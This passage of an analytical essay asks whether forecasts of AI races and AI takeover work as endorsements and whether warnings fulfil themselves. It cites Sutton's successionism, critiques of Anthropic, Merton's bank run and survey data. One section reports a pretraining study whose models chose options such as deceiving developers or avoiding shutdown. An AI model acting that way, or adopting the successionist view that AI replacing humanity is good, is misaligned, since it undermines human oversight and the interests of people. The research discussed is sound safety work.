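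When people misjudge their own situation, an accurate prediction of what they will do can be bad advice. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argued that AI companies behaving as if they were in a race doesn't prove they are in one, since chess champions might play furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She compared the companies to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. An observer could correctly predict that every city will pull in its horse and still advise against it. One reader suggested putting the competitors in different districts of the same city, which fits the argument better because one bad horse could then doom everybody.

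Some people who describe an AI race mean it as a call to win. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He then asks whether "we" can stay ahead of "the authoritarian powers". A reader who takes this passage as advice to hurry has understood it correctly, though Aschenbrenner could be right about the military advantage and still be wrong that hurrying is wise.

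### "Nobody can stop it"

Philosophers widely accept that "ought implies can". As Immanuel Kant put it, duty "commands nothing but what we can do". By this principle, if nobody can prevent AI from taking over, nobody has a duty to prevent it. A listener who accepts the principle may therefore take "this is inevitable" to mean that nobody involved is to blame.

Most other people seem to reject the principle. In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Buckwalter and Turri (2015) told 80 people in the United States about Walter, who has promised to pick someone up from the airport but can't because of either a serious car accident or clinical depression. Given four statements to choose from, 80 percent of those who read about the accident and 88 percent of those who read about the depression chose the one saying that Walter was obligated to go but unable to. In a second experiment, participants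 read about a playground safety worker who sees broken glass but can't pick it up because of sudden paralysis or a panic attack. Between 88 and 98 percent of each group still thought that he ought to pick it up or had a duty to.

Ability mattered much more for blame. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' blame ratings for Walter averaged 1.95 after the accident and 4.49 when he was depressed. Only 32 percent believed that depression made him literally unable to go, which may explain the difference.

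The results about duty have another possible explanation. Someone might call Walter "obligated" only because he made a promise and still owes the traveler something, such as a phone call or an apology. The safety worker made no promise, but he took a job that involves picking up broken glass. So these two experiments are better evidence about duties people have taken on than about a general duty to prevent catastrophes. AI companies have made public commitments about safety, which makes them more like Walter than a bystander.

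If the findings carry over to AI, a speaker who calls a takeover inevitable will convince few listeners that companies have no duty to prevent it, but may well lead listeners to blame the companies less.

Having a complete excuse for not preventing something doesn't give someone a reason to take part in it. A person who can't stop a riot may have no duty to stop it, but still shouldn't join in. To get from "someone will build this" to "we should build it", a speaker needs a further premise, such as that "we" would build it more safely. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, of the startup Mechanize, make this move very quickly in a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit. They write that "the only real choice" is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. They leave out the options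 of preventing or delaying it, which makes hastening it look like the only way to have any influence.

"I can't stop it" is also a much weaker claim than "no one can". Suppose five labs are racing, and each truthfully says that the other four would carry on if it quit. The race might still end if all five quit together, or if governments made them. Grace complains that people who say "we" can't slow AI down usually have a small group in mind, such as AI safety researchers or the United States. She points out that if the United States would accept limits but fears that China would ignore them, then China is in an excellent position to propose limits on both countries, and someone could explain this to people in China.

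Grace also lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have held back for ethical or safety reasons, including human cloning, nuclear energy and some medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list is good evidence that people don't pursue every valuable technology as fast as they can, but weaker evidence that they could stop AI, because few of her examples promised both so much money and so much military power, and several of them only slowed down. Even a temporary delay can matter, though Grace thinks people tend to treat it as no delay at all.

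### Speakers who welcome the outcome

Richard Sutton helped to develop reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organization can act for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
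2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. They are predictions, so someone could accept them with horror, and Sutton said that the possible outcomes include bad ones. The first step supports Sutton's conclusion less than it seems to, because people can all avoid something without a world government. Grace gives the examples of human cloning, which countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided without any explicit agreement, and eating sand, which hardly anyone wants to do. If superintelligence would be a disaster for whoever built it, spreading that information might achieve much of what a treaty would.

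Sutton's reasons for approving are separate from the four steps. He told Patel that he encourages people "to think positively about it". People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building an intelligent machine would be a triumph of that effort. He ranks the arrival of designed beings among the four great stages of the universe, along with stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He also considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

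On another occasion he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* He is also helping to build such systems. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to develop agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

A listener who thinks Sutton favors AI succession has therefore understood him, and can argue with his reasons, as Patel did. When Sutton suggested that people might regard AIs as part of humanity, Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and we would still worry about handing power to them. He answered the point about being open to change by saying that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and said that change should be voluntary. This is hard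 to reconcile with his first argument, because a change that is bound to happen will also affect people who didn't choose it.

Approving of something because it is coming is what the philosopher Karl Popper called "moral futurism," the view that whoever is going to win is in the right. He considered it no better than the view that whoever holds power today is in the right, since only the date is different. Someone certain which side would win would still have to decide whether to join it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can foretell its course. Mises Institute's *Karl Popper on Marx* quotes his main accusation against Karl Marx, that he had "misled scores of intelligent people" into thinking prophecy was the scientific way to approach social problems. Popper considered this more serious than the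 failure of Marx's prophecies. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) summarizes his worry that historicism lets leaders excuse any amount of present suffering by pointing to the glorious future they are helping along.

Popper's criticism applies only partly to Sutton, who has reasons for welcoming succession besides expecting it. His list of cosmic stages comes closest to moral futurism, since a later stage need not be better than an earlier one. The criticism fits Guillaume Verdon better. Under the name Beff Jezos, Verdon founded e/acc, a movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible. In a passage Kulveit quotes, Verdon writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, and that one goal of e/acc is to help this process accelerate. "Favors" here only means "makes more probable", but Verdon goes on to treat what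 is probable as something people should help bring about.

Kulveit is more interested in why such views spread than in whether they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit argues that ideas tend to catch on when they relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A builder who adopts successionism can see the replacement of humanity as an achievement and no longer has to feel like a villain. Kulveit adds that builders more often find relief in other ideas, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". The experiments in which people came to like traffic laws that they expected to be stuck with give him a little support, although giving up a phone while driving is a far smaller sacrifice than accepting the replacement of humanity.

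This account risks explaining away the views of people who have thought hard about the future and sincerely disagree. Kulveit calls successionist ideologies "false and dangerous" but puts most of his arguments against them in an appendix. One reader objected that someone could explain fear of AI in the same way, as a belief that spreads because people enjoy knowing an important secret. Kulveit answered that questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so those without much philosophical discipline tend to adopt whatever suits their existing beliefs. That may be true, but it is as much a reason to distrust successionism's opponents as its supporters. Critics of successionism still have to answer the arguments for it, just as critics who call fear of power-seeking AI projection still have to answer the arguments for that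 fear.

### Companies that warn and build

Unlike Sutton, Anthropic describes the future it is working toward as possibly disastrous. Its share prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create a "race to the top" by proving that a careful developer can succeed commercially, which would lead others to compete on safety. Huamani (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had recently said it puts safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict.

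The company is relying on a conditional recommendation that a careful developer should be among the leaders if others will build dangerous AI anyway. This is good advice only if the others would go ahead regardless, the company is more careful than they are, and the benefit of its caution outweighs any harm from speeding them up. Grace's article in *Time* compares the risk to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by walking carefully. One person realizes that sprinting might break the ice, but Bob might sprint anyway, so the person thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

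When a company is building AI, people are right to hear a recommendation to build it, but wrong to conclude that the company must like the race. In the first table of payoffs, a lab that would much rather have both labs hold will still race, so racing alone doesn't show whether a lab is reluctant or eager. The two kinds of lab should differ in how they treat a possible agreement. A reluctant lab has good reason to work for rules that bind its rivals as well as itself, while an eager one will resist them.

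Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes to a similar view on moral grounds. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because one expects to do it more safely than competitors would. But he is confident that anyone who does so has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

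Other critics doubt that the warnings are sincere. One commenter on *Let's think about slowing down AI* wrote that outsiders are tempted to suspect insincerity when a developer raises safety concerns and then goes ahead without solving them. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. It argued that such warnings also work as advertisements, because a product that could transform history sounds like a good investment and a company that calls itself the responsible one has an advantage over its competitors.

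The timing of a warning is weak evidence that it is marketing, because large AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before a deal. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw this as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing before the share sale. Axios pointed out that influential researchers had been giving similar warnings for years, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is an odd thing to tell potential investors. A warning can also be both profitable and sincere, just as a company that sells flood insurance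 benefits when people worry about floods and may still be right about the risk.

The New Republic's article makes an inevitability claim of its own. It concludes that even if the people building AI wanted to stop, "the system cannot allow it", because employees would leave, investors would sue and China would continue. This places less blame on the companies than the rest of the article does. The claim also concerns what one company could do alone, whereas governments could change the system for many companies at once.

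Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organized a different kind of criticism, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers complain that Anthropic is trying to be the first to build self-improving AI even though it warns that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control", and they conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". They object that the company is acting against its own warning; they have not mistaken the warning for approval. People can make that objection whether or not they believe the warning. Soares signed, but so did Verdon, who wants faster progress, and Pinker, who had dismissed stories of AI takeover as projection.

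*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges that the center made in support of the statement. Some distinguish an eager racer from a reluctant one better than others.

| Charge against Anthropic | Would a reluctant racer do the same? |
|---|---|
| It presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. | Probably, since any company in the race has to raise money by showing that it can win. |
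| In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause on its own. | Yes, if L is below 1, because a lab that pauses alone only falls behind. No, if L is above 1, because pausing alone is then the better choice. |
| It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. | No, if the bills would have bound its rivals too and were well designed. |

The charge about lobbying is therefore the most serious, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that a draft bill leaked from the company was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He thought the draft might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company could propose such a bill because it wants weak rules, or because it wants one set of national rules and has a different idea of what they should be.

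The announcement that accompanied the statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), goes further and accuses Anthropic of a reckless attempt to "consolidate power". This accusation concerns motive as well as conduct, and the three charges do not establish the motive, since a company that sincerely believed in a race to the top could have done most of the same things. Hendrycks told reporters that the danger is "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which allows that the company may be sincere. His comment also shows that he does not excuse companies that race, though some readers of his evolutionary argument might have thought he did.

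### Questions to ask about a forecast

Listeners can often find out whether a forecast comes with a recommendation by asking a few questions. They need to ask about each forecast separately, because a speaker may welcome one change and dread another. Amodei, for example, welcomes AI that makes safety-critical decisions but dreads AI that governs.

- **Would the speaker be relieved if the forecast turned out to be wrong?** The AI developer who told Teslo that a handover was not his preferred outcome presumably would be, while Sutton would probably be disappointed. Reporters could simply ask.
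- **Whose success is the speaker measuring?** A forecast about which firms will win contains advice for the firms, but none for a voter who is deciding what to allow them to do.
- **Exactly who can't prevent the outcome?** If the answer is one lab or one country, the speaker should be able to say what would happen if several of them acted together.
- **Which options has the speaker left out?** Someone who offers a choice between leading a race and losing it has already decided against trying to end it.
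- **What has the speaker done about the conditions that supposedly force everyone's hand?** A speaker who says "we would stop if the others did" can show it by supporting a specific agreement and accepting inspections. If the speaker opposes every such proposal, listeners can reasonably conclude that the speaker prefers the race.

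## Can a warning help to bring about what it warns of?

A person can dread an AI race, support every serious proposal to end it, and still make it more likely by talking about it. Critics who point this out are objecting to the effects of the person's words, not accusing them of approving of the race. The Sociobiology Study Group's 1976 complaint about Wilson was also about the effects of his words.

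### Merton's bank run

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named this kind of effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief come true. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumor that it can't repay them. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton noted that this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. He also gave the example of two countries that think war between them is "inevitable". Each arms against the other, and the weapons help to start the war.

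Merton also mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. Such a prophecy leads people to act in ways that keep it from coming true, as when a town builds a levee because of a flood forecast.

A warning about AI does not have to be false at first to help cause what it predicts. If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and people's reactions to the warning raise that to 15 percent, the warning has done harm even though the danger was real all along. To show that this has happened, a critic needs evidence of four things:

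1. People heard the warning.
2. It changed what they believed.
3. They acted differently because of the new belief.
4. Their actions made the outcome more likely.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets out a similar sequence and uses it to question a well-known example. Merton thought white Americans gave black Americans worse schools because they believed them less intelligent, and that the poor schooling then seemed to prove them right. Biggs suspects that the belief was mostly a rationalization for hatred and fear. If so, correcting the belief would not have improved the schools, and Merton's explanation fails at the third step.

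Even bank runs are weaker examples than they seem. Biggs finds little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail, though runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals. In the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his story, the banks that failed already differed financially from those that survived.

### Does talk of an AI race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early critics of describing AI development as a race. They considered the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race, and worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. They also acknowledged that the narrative partly reflected real changes in what companies and governments were doing. An article in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) similarly argued that the perception of a race would lead countries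 to rush out unsafe AI.

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* extended the criticism to people who warn about superintelligence. According to the editorial, the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop and control it.

A warning could help to bring about what it warns of for the same reason that bank runs happen. Biggs points out that people will act on an unproven belief when waiting is dangerous and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A depositor who takes money out of a sound bank loses little, while one who leaves it in a failing bank may lose everything. A government may likewise think that falling behind in AI is much worse than spending too much on it.

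There is good evidence that officials heard talk of a race and that many believed it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan. During Joe Biden's presidency, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with his senior team "came back to China".

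It is less clear that talk of an AI race changed what governments did. The Pentagon's AI funding request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. But officials did not need American companies to tell them that China was a competitor, because the Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Biden's officials cited the race as a reason to keep American chips out of China, while Trump's adviser David Sacks cited it as a reason to sell them there. In some cases the race may have been an excuse for a policy that people wanted anyway, which is Biggs's objection to Merton's story about schools.

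A warning could also be a sales pitch. *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was just trying to sell them something.

The fourth step has the least support. Transformer argues that the United States misunderstands China, whose main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading useful AI through the economy. If this is right, the belief in a race to superintelligence was false to begin with, as Merton's definition requires. But it also means years of American talk had not yet drawn the Chinese government into such a race. The article's most direct evidence of an effect inside China is one anecdote. A participant at a Shanghai conference said that the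 American plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. The article is also not independent of the 2018 criticism, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the study it is based on.

Academic work on AI narratives mostly examines the narratives, not their effects. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts: one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants faster progress, and a statement by a group concerned with AI's present harms. They concluded that such stories can narrow the choices governments consider by making AI's future look fixed. They did not test whether the stories had influenced any government in this way. Their conclusion also fits the first text poorly, because the institute calls for an international effort to halt or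 strictly regulate AI development, which would be pointless if the future were fixed.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of messages about an AI race in a survey of 2,000 Americans, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. A second group read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. The third and fourth groups read that the race could cause catastrophic accidents. The third group then read a quotation from Elon Musk, who said competition over AI was the most likely cause of World War III. The fourth group instead read one from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in history but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

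| Message | Agreed that the US should invest more in military AI | Disagreed | Agreed that the US should work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Risk of war, with Musk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Risk of war, with Hawking | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The call to stay ahead of China did not make people more willing to invest in military AI. Of the messages Zhang and Dafoe tested, only the one with Musk's quotation had a statistically clear effect, and it lowered support for military AI, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. That effect may not be reliable, because they made six comparisons and the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents had no such effect when it was followed by a quotation from Hawking instead. The full wording in GovAI (2019) also shows a larger problem with using the experiment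 to judge talk of a race, because even the control group had read that a race was beginning. The results therefore can't show what happens when people hear that for the first time.

A Gallup poll of 3,128 adults comes closer to that question. It found that 39 percent supported developing AI weapons, but 53 percent did if another country was already building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). So believing that a rival is racing can make people more willing to race, at least in answer to a hypothetical question. But fear of China does not outweigh every other concern. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI regulation even if it might cost the United States its lead.

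### Did warnings help to start the AI labs?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known person predicting that superintelligence will kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but other evidence supports much of what he said.

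Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Through it they met the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Musk also invested in DeepMind, and explained in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI because it could be dangerous.

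The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book of warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That May he emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible, and that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI in December. Some of its researchers later left, alarmed at how fast the company was moving, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

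The first three steps therefore have unusually good support, at least for OpenAI. Altman had read the warnings, said he believed them, and gave the danger as a reason for starting a lab. But Bostrom's book alone did not persuade him to start one. He also had to believe that nobody could stop AI and that his group would handle it better than Google. Biggs observes that theories are especially likely to move people to act when they combine a prediction with an ideal, as when Marxists who thought revolution was inevitable worked to bring it about. Altman's email also combines a prediction with an ideal.

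A warning about how powerful AI could become can also work as an advertisement, so some founders and investors may have responded more to the promise than to the danger. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus makes this complaint about government, writing that the claims of people who think AGI is near "whet Hegseth's appetite". Legg, by contrast, has said that he became convinced AGI was coming after reading a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to it.

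Whether the warnings made a disaster more likely is mostly conjecture. Google had started its own deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. So someone would probably have built large language models even without DeepMind or OpenAI. Still, OpenAI was the first to bet heavily on making them bigger, and the success of ChatGPT led other companies to spend much more. AI would plausibly have developed more slowly without OpenAI, though nobody knows by how much. Faster development also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, because the people who would have built AI instead might have worried less about safety than the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI did.

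### Do AI models learn misbehavior from texts about it?

A warning might also affect AI directly. Companies train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, including essays and novels about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. If most texts about AI describe it as treacherous, a model told that it is an AI assistant may behave treacherously, because it was trained to predict that behavior from AI. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this danger under the name TurnTrout (2025) in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

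Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) carried out the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small, 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the training text, which showed AI systems in risky situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

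The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Of these scenarios, 2,671 were based on articles, blog posts and similar sources, and the added documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
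|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Texts about AI clearly affected the models' answers, but the evidence that warnings do harm is weaker than the first two rows suggest. The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing warnings. Adding documents about bad AI, a more specific test, raised misaligned choices by only six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice 50 percent of the time, so a rate of 51 percent does not suggest a strong tendency to misbehave.

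Documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect. Many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so a text can apparently discuss the danger in detail and still improve a model's behavior.

Companies normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe before releasing it. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model that had learned from documents about bad AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that familiarity with bad behavior may make it easier to train away. But the harm lasted in some versions where they added the documents about bad AI only near the end of the initial training. The benefit of documents about good AI also lasted. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AI made misaligned choices 9 percent of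 the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and limited resources allowed only one training run for each version. A model's choice between two answers is also weak evidence of what an AI agent would do during days of work. Producing a six-point change took millions of documents, so a single essay is unlikely to matter.

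If the effect turns out to be serious in larger models, people can still write about the danger, because developers can leave such texts out of the training data or add better examples. One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* expected people to use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who speculates about dangerous AI. But Tice and colleagues credit Turner's essay, among others, with making their study possible, so his warning has already helped researchers find a way to reduce the danger he described.

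### Warnings that work

Other warnings have led people to try to prevent what they predict. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament that September. In November the British government set up an institute to test advanced AI, and one of the institute's researchers co-wrote *Alignment Pretraining*.

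The center also helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety. Opponents warned in turn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor vetoed it in 2024. No one can say how much that argument contributed to the veto, but the case shows that people can use talk of a race to argue against regulation as well as for spending.

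A few developers have held back. Anthropic had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic's delay of about a year did not stop the rush that ChatGPT set off.

Safety research can also speed up the technology that worries the researchers. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, which included Legg and Dario Amodei, published a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behavior. They hoped it would help AI pursue goals that are hard to write down. The method made AI both easier to control and more profitable to build. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which follows instructions and has been an enormous commercial success.

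So the evidence that warnings prevent harm has the same gap as the evidence that they cause it. People heard, believed and acted on the warnings, but nobody can yet show whether this made a disaster more or less likely. Anyone who credits the warnings for Britain's institute or blames them for OpenAI should count both as effects.

Keeping quiet has risks too. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that *Nature* had not considered what would happen if it was wrong to dismiss the danger. Their objection has become stronger since. In 2010 a warning could introduce an investor to the idea that AGI was possible and bring new money into the field. Companies and governments now know what AI might be worth to them. They would keep building it even if everyone who feared it stopped talking, and voters and legislators would then hear about AI mainly from the people selling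 it.

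## How can a risk argument be written so that it is not taken for approval?

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" and the scenario *AI 2027* show how hard it is to separate a forecast from a recommendation. Some readers took each of them for advocacy, and some of those readers had reason to. The closest experiments on wording tested messages about stolen wood and household electricity, so they support only cautious advice about AI warnings.

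### Hanson's forecast without a warning

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published *The Age of Em* in 2016. An "em" is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain that thinks and acts as that person would. Hanson asked what would happen if anyone could copy the most productive workers as often as they liked. He concluded that ems would do nearly all the work for wages close to subsistence. Ordinary humans would become something like retirees, outnumbered but rich from their investments.

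Hanson wrote that his book "violates a standard taboo" by assuming that politics and other institutions will not stop changes many people would regret, including a world run by robots (quoted in Econlib, 2016). He described the taboo in a blog post, *Problem, No Solution Taboo?* When politics might solve a problem, he wrote, people accept talk of failure only from someone trying to scare everyone into working harder on it, and a person who instead works out how to live with the failure seems disloyal and hostile to those it will hurt. If Hanson is right, a forecast without a warning can sound like approval just because listeners expected a warning.

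His colleague Bryan Caplan was glad that Hanson had written the book, but objected to both its alarming and its soothing passages. Caplan pointed out that humans are fabulously wealthy in Hanson's scenario, so robots would "dominate" them only in the sense that workers dominate shareholders. In a soothing passage, Hanson reminded readers that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan replied that no parent would feel better to hear that their child faced the same fate as nearly every animal that ever lived.

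Hanson answered, "It isn't my job to make readers like the age of em". In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. He said Hanson would present the em world favorably, protest, when challenged, that he was only describing it, and resume "his advocacy" a few days later.

The remark about subsistence wages could be made just to show that the forecast is plausible, since a return to the historical norm is easier to believe than something entirely new. But Hanson did hold a value that made the em world look better. In the comments on Econlib, he told a critic that horror at his views made sense only to people who think a creature must be made of particular atoms to matter morally. A world with trillions of ems could be wonderful if they are conscious and matter as much as we do, but it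 looks bleak to someone who doubts that software can be conscious.

In the book, Hanson declined to take a position on whether ems are conscious, so readers had to supply the bridging premise themselves. Caplan found "a very comforting vision of the future", at least for biological humans. A blogger who writes as Socrates (2016) called the book an "efficiency utopia" and thought it contained horrendous statements. According to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson also put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Readers can judge from those odds how far to trust the details, but not whether Hanson would like them.

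### Bostrom and mass surveillance

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it, as nuclear bombs might have done if anyone could make one in a kitchen. His hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball and that we will eventually draw it if research continues. It would almost certainly devastate civilization unless governments had become able to stop nearly anyone from misusing a technology and to solve the worst problems of cooperation between countries.

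Bostrom described what that kind of policing might involve. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers would step in when software flagged something suspicious. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how a government could abuse the system.

The Next Web (2019) called Bostrom's possible remedies "terrifying" and summed up two of them as a "ubiquitous surveillance state" and a "one-world government", but added that he was not endorsing the hypothesis as correct. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported that he had suggested mass surveillance in a conversation with the head of TED. Bostrom told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", but describes what a general ability to protect civilization from black balls would require.

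Bostrom mostly argues that we need extremely effective policing if the urn contains a black ball and we want protection from every such ball. But he also goes further. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes him as writing that these reflections give us a "pro tanto reason" to support more surveillance and preventive policing. A pro tanto reason counts in favor of something but can be outweighed by stronger reasons against it. It is therefore accurate to say that Bostrom gave an argument for surveillance, but saying that he wants everyone to wear a tag leaves out both conditions and the possibility that stronger reasons outweigh this one.

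"Pro tanto" is precise, but few newspaper readers know it. Bostrom could have written, "Surveillance might save us from some disasters, but it might also make a dictatorship permanent, and I have not concluded that we should build it." A reporter would have found that harder to turn into a call for surveillance tags. Bostrom also left his confidence vague when he wrote that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, since that fits a probability of either 20 or 80 percent.

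### The two endings of *AI 2027*

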